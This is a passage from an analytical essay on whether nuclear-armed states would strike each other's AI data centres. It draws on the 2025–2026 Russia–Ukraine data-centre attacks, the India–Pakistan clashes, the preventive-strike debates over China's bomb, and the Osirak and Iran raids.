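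Russia had made itself more vulnerable to strikes on data centers by requiring companies to store data inside the country, while Ukraine keeps copies of critical data on servers in allied European countries. When Russia damaged one Kyiv data center on September 25, the center's owner said every service continued from backup sites, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Backups work well for a bank or a television channel but less well for an AI project, because a copy of a model is of limited use without the chips to continue training it.

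The nuclear warning came later and was more general. On November 23, Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, published an article in a Moscow law journal. The Ukrainian-language *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари* (2026) summarizes an analysis of the article by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. Medvedev wrote that Ukrainian and Western actions had already created situations in which Russian doctrine allowed a nuclear response, but that Moscow had not yet seen a "direct necessity" for one. Open Magazine's *Medvedev Says Ukraine, NATO Actions Have Prompted Russia to Consider Nuclear Strikes* (2026) reports that he also said any response would depend on the damage done and on proportionality.

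If Medvedev meant what he wrote, Russia's real threshold for nuclear use is much higher than its published conditions. There is reason to doubt him, because he often makes nuclear threats and benefits when Russia seems close to carrying them out. The Institute for the Study of War thinks such threats are meant to get Western governments to restrain Ukraine. But he had nothing to gain from admitting that the conditions had been met and Russia had not acted, so that admission is more believable than the threat.

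On October 18, someone reportedly tried to set fire to a data center in Vilnius, Lithuania, a NATO member. Lithuania's prime minister blamed Russia. CEOBS thinks the arsonists were more likely after equipment for Starlink, the American satellite internet service, so the attempt may have had nothing to do with Yandex. If Russia was behind it, the contrast with Ukraine fits the stability-instability paradox well, because Russia bombs data centers in Ukraine, which has no nuclear allies bound to defend it, but used deniable arson in Lithuania, which has such allies.

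### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

Strikes on a few Russian data centers are a poor test of how a nuclear power reacts to attack, because Russia could lose them and remain just as secure. Ukraine had already attacked a far more sensitive target, Russia's long-range bombers. On June 1, 2025, it launched 117 drones from trucks it had secretly driven deep into Russia and damaged bombers at several air bases. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials thought the number was closer to 20, with about 10 destroyed.

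Russia had been using the bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, but they can also carry nuclear weapons. The attack on them came closer to meeting the condition in Russia's doctrine about disrupting a nuclear response than the strikes on Yandex did. But Russia could still have retaliated with its submarines and land-based missiles, so losing some bombers did not threaten its ability to destroy an enemy.

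On the night of June 5, Russia launched about 400 drones and more than 40 missiles at Ukraine and called this a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts." But it had launched about 470 drones in a single night just before Ukraine attacked the bombers, so, as with Yandex, the retaliation is hard to tell apart from the war Russia was already fighting. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators still met in Istanbul on June 2, as planned.

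Russia may have held back because it had few ways left to escalate, rather than out of restraint. It was already bombing Ukrainian cities almost every night, and the remaining options, such as attacking a NATO country or using a nuclear weapon, were extremely dangerous for Russia itself. China would be in a very different position if the United States bombed one of its data centers in peacetime, because it would have many military responses it had not yet used, most of which would escalate the conflict.

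### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, so their fighting in May 2025 is a closer parallel to a clash between the United States and China. On April 22, gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called for a neutral investigation. On May 7, India fired missiles at what it described as terrorist sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. It called the strikes "non-escalatory" and said it had avoided Pakistani military targets.

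Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, and each side sent drones against the other. By May 10, India was striking Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and Pakistan was attacking Indian bases. President Trump announced a ceasefire that day, after dozens of people had died on each side.

India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, bombed each other's territory for four days without using nuclear weapons. That weakens the claim that any open strike on a nuclear power would lead to catastrophe. It gives much less support to the idea that deniable attacks are safe, because India used force only 15 days after the killings, though it never persuaded Pakistan or most other governments that the Pakistani state had ordered them.

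India had tolerated far more in the past. The table lists four attacks that it blamed on groups based in Pakistan.

| Attack | People killed | India's military response |
|---|---|---|
| Mumbai, 2008 | 166 | None |
| Uri, 2016 | 19 | Raids across the line that divides Kashmir |
| Pulwama, 2019 | 40 | An air strike inside Pakistan |
| Pahalgam, 2025 | 26 | Missile and air strikes, followed by four days of fighting |

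The response grew each time even though the number of deaths did not, which is consistent with a victim losing patience. A change of government may explain some of it, since Narendra Modi, who came to power in 2014, had promised to be tougher on Pakistan. The threshold for an armed response can therefore drop after an election or after repeated incidents, and a potential saboteur may discover this only when the victim strikes back.

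The parallel with AI sabotage has limits. Gunmen who kill tourists anger the public in a way that a ruined training run would not. India and Pakistan also had an outside power that both would listen to. American officials telephoned both governments as the fighting grew, although India denies that they mediated. It is hard to think of a country that both Washington and Beijing would listen to in the same way.

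### Two preventive attacks on China that never happened

Bombing a rival's data centers to stop it from building superintelligence would resemble bombing its nuclear program to stop it from building a weapon. China's nuclear program has twice been a possible target of such an attack.

In the early 1960s, American officials feared that a Chinese bomb would make Mao Zedong's government far more aggressive. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs their debate over how to respond from declassified documents. In July 1963, President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take joint action against China's nuclear program or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. Officials studied an overt air attack, sabotage by agents inside China, and a parachute raid by commandos from Taiwan.

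Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in 1964 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. He also doubted that the United States had found all the important sites, or that destroying them would do more than delay the program. In September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. They preferred to let China test a bomb, but would consider attacking its nuclear sites if the two countries started fighting for some other reason. China tested its first bomb on October 16.

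In the notation above, American officials thought *B* was modest and *s* was uncertain. They feared a conventional war in Asia and how the Soviet Union might respond, but not Chinese nuclear retaliation, because China had no nuclear weapons yet. This supports Fearon's view that a government can decide to live with a rival's breakthrough, even one it has dreaded for years.

It also supports the RAND researchers' doubts about timing. In August 1964, American intelligence agencies thought China would probably not test a bomb until after the end of the year, and they were wrong about which material it would use. An American president planning to strike at the last possible moment would have been too late. A government trying to time an attack on an AI project would face the same problem, and it would have no test site to photograph.

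The Soviet Union came closer to attacking. In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri River and killed about 30 soldiers. Soviet forces counterattacked two weeks later, and the clashes continued into the summer. In August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. The Americans made it known that they would disapprove.

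By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb and had a few weapons it might have been able to deliver. The Soviet premier met his Chinese counterpart at Beijing's airport in September. In October, China's leaders were frightened enough to leave Beijing and put their forces on alert, and border talks began that month. Historians still disagree about whether the Soviet Union meant to attack or only wanted to scare China into negotiating.

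Moscow had three reasons for restraint. A few Chinese bombs might have survived the attack and hit Soviet cities, a land war with China could have lasted for years, and the United States might have taken advantage of the war. The case fits the claim that fear of war deters an open preventive attack on a nuclear power, even a weak one. It cannot show that nuclear weapons were decisive, because the other two reasons would have made a sensible leader hesitate anyway.

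These decisions are also a reason not to treat official planning for an attack as strong evidence that one will follow. Stokes has recommended an exercise on intervening against a Chinese AGI project. It would resemble the studies of 1963 and 1964, which ended in a decision not to attack.

### Preventive attacks on Iraq and Iran

Governments have been more willing to strike countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Iraq was at war with Iran and did not strike back. The United Nations Security Council condemned the attack, and the United States briefly delayed a delivery of fighter aircraft to Israel.

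Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor at first looked like an easy success. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, argues that it led Saddam Hussein to begin a determined secret weapons program, when Iraq had previously only been drifting toward one. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large enrichment effort that outsiders had mostly missed. A country whose AI data centers were bombed might also move the work somewhere hidden and give it far more money. The work would be harder to hide, though, if it still needed tens of thousands of chips and a power station.

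The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 was much larger. Israel began bombing on June 13, and on June 22 American bombers struck three sites, including Natanz and a plant buried under a mountain at Fordow. The next day, Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar, after giving enough warning that nobody died there. A ceasefire between Israel and Iran began on June 24. The first leaked American estimate was that the strikes had delayed Iran's program by only a few months, but the Pentagon later said up to two years. Estimates of the delay caused by Stuxnet cover a similar range, although the bombing involved far more force.

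In July 2025, that year's bombing of Iran could have served as an example of a preventive attack that stayed limited. By March 2026, the United States and Iran were at war, and Iranian drones were hitting Amazon's data centers. The bombing did not necessarily cause the later war, but it clearly did not settle the dispute. Whether an attack counts as limited depends on how long afterward one looks, and a few weeks is too short.

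In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear program or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider it when they had fought the target before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. These results held up when the researchers allowed for other explanations. They concluded that states will accept serious consequences to attack if they feel threatened enough by the prospect of a particular country getting nuclear weapons.

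That conclusion weakens the broad claim that no one will attack, because it suggests that a frightened government may attack despite the consequences. The pattern gives a mixed forecast for the United States and China, whose interests diverge sharply but who have not fought a large war against each other since 1953. The finding about autocracy suggests that an American attack on China is somewhat more likely than a Chinese attack on the United States.

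The data are a weaker guide to how fear of nuclear war affects the decision to attack. Most of the targets did not yet have nuclear weapons, so the attackers were trying to prevent a danger that anyone attacking an American or Chinese data center would already face. The study also groups serious plans with actual attacks. A government may have different reasons for drawing up a plan than for carrying it out, as the American decision in 1964 shows.

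### How far these cases apply to the United States and China

The table lists eight open attacks on states that had nuclear weapons, chosen because they are well known. A complete list would be longer.

| Attack | Did the attacker have nuclear weapons? | Was a war already under way? | What the victim did |
|---|---|---|---|
| China on Soviet border troops, 1969 | A few | No | Counterattacked, then threatened a wider war |
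| Iraqi missiles at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, 1991 | No | Yes, between Iraq and an American-led coalition | Did not retaliate |
| Pakistan's occupation of Indian posts near Kargil, 1999 | Yes | No | Retook the posts but did not cross into Pakistani territory |
| India's air strike in Pakistan, 2019 | Yes | No | Launched its own air strike the next day |
| India's missile strikes in Pakistan, 2025 | Yes | No | Fought for four days |
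| Ukraine on Russian bombers, 2025 | No | Yes | Continued bombing Ukraine |
| Iran on Amazon's Gulf data centers, 2026 | No | Yes | The United States continued its war with Iran |
| Ukraine on Yandex, 2026 | No | Yes | Hit more Ukrainian data centers and protected its own |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of these cases, which is reassuring, but eight cases are too few to rule out a small risk. If each attack had carried an independent 10 percent chance of nuclear war, there would still have been a 43 percent chance that none led to nuclear war.

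The fourth column is more useful read with the third. In all four wartime cases, the victim either did nothing new or did slightly more of what it was already doing. In all four peacetime cases, the victim responded with military force even though the attacker had nuclear weapons. An American or Chinese strike on the other's data centers in peacetime would belong to the second group, so the best guess is that the victim would hit back, though the record is thin.

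All four conflicts stayed limited, which is evidence against the idea that fighting between nuclear powers inevitably escalates out of control. But they mostly took place along disputed borders, where both governments had long experience of fighting and a rough sense of how far the other would go. The United States and China have no such experience of attacks on each other's homeland. A strike on a major American data center would also damage something Washington considers central to its future.

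The two attacks in 2026 disprove the broad claim that no one would dare to strike a nuclear power's AI infrastructure. They do not disprove the narrower claim that no nuclear-armed state would openly bomb another's data centers, since none has done so. Neither Amazon's Gulf sites nor Yandex's supercomputers were about to produce a decisive technology, so the attacks do not show what a government would do if it believed that a rival's data centers were about to produce one, or how a nuclear power would respond if it lost such a project in peacetime.

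These cases suggest that an attack is most likely once a war is under way. Ukraine and Iran struck when they were already at war, and President Johnson's advisers planned to reconsider attacking China's nuclear sites if fighting broke out for another reason. Similarly, a war over Taiwan might lead a government to bomb data centers in the first week, even if it would never have started a war over them.
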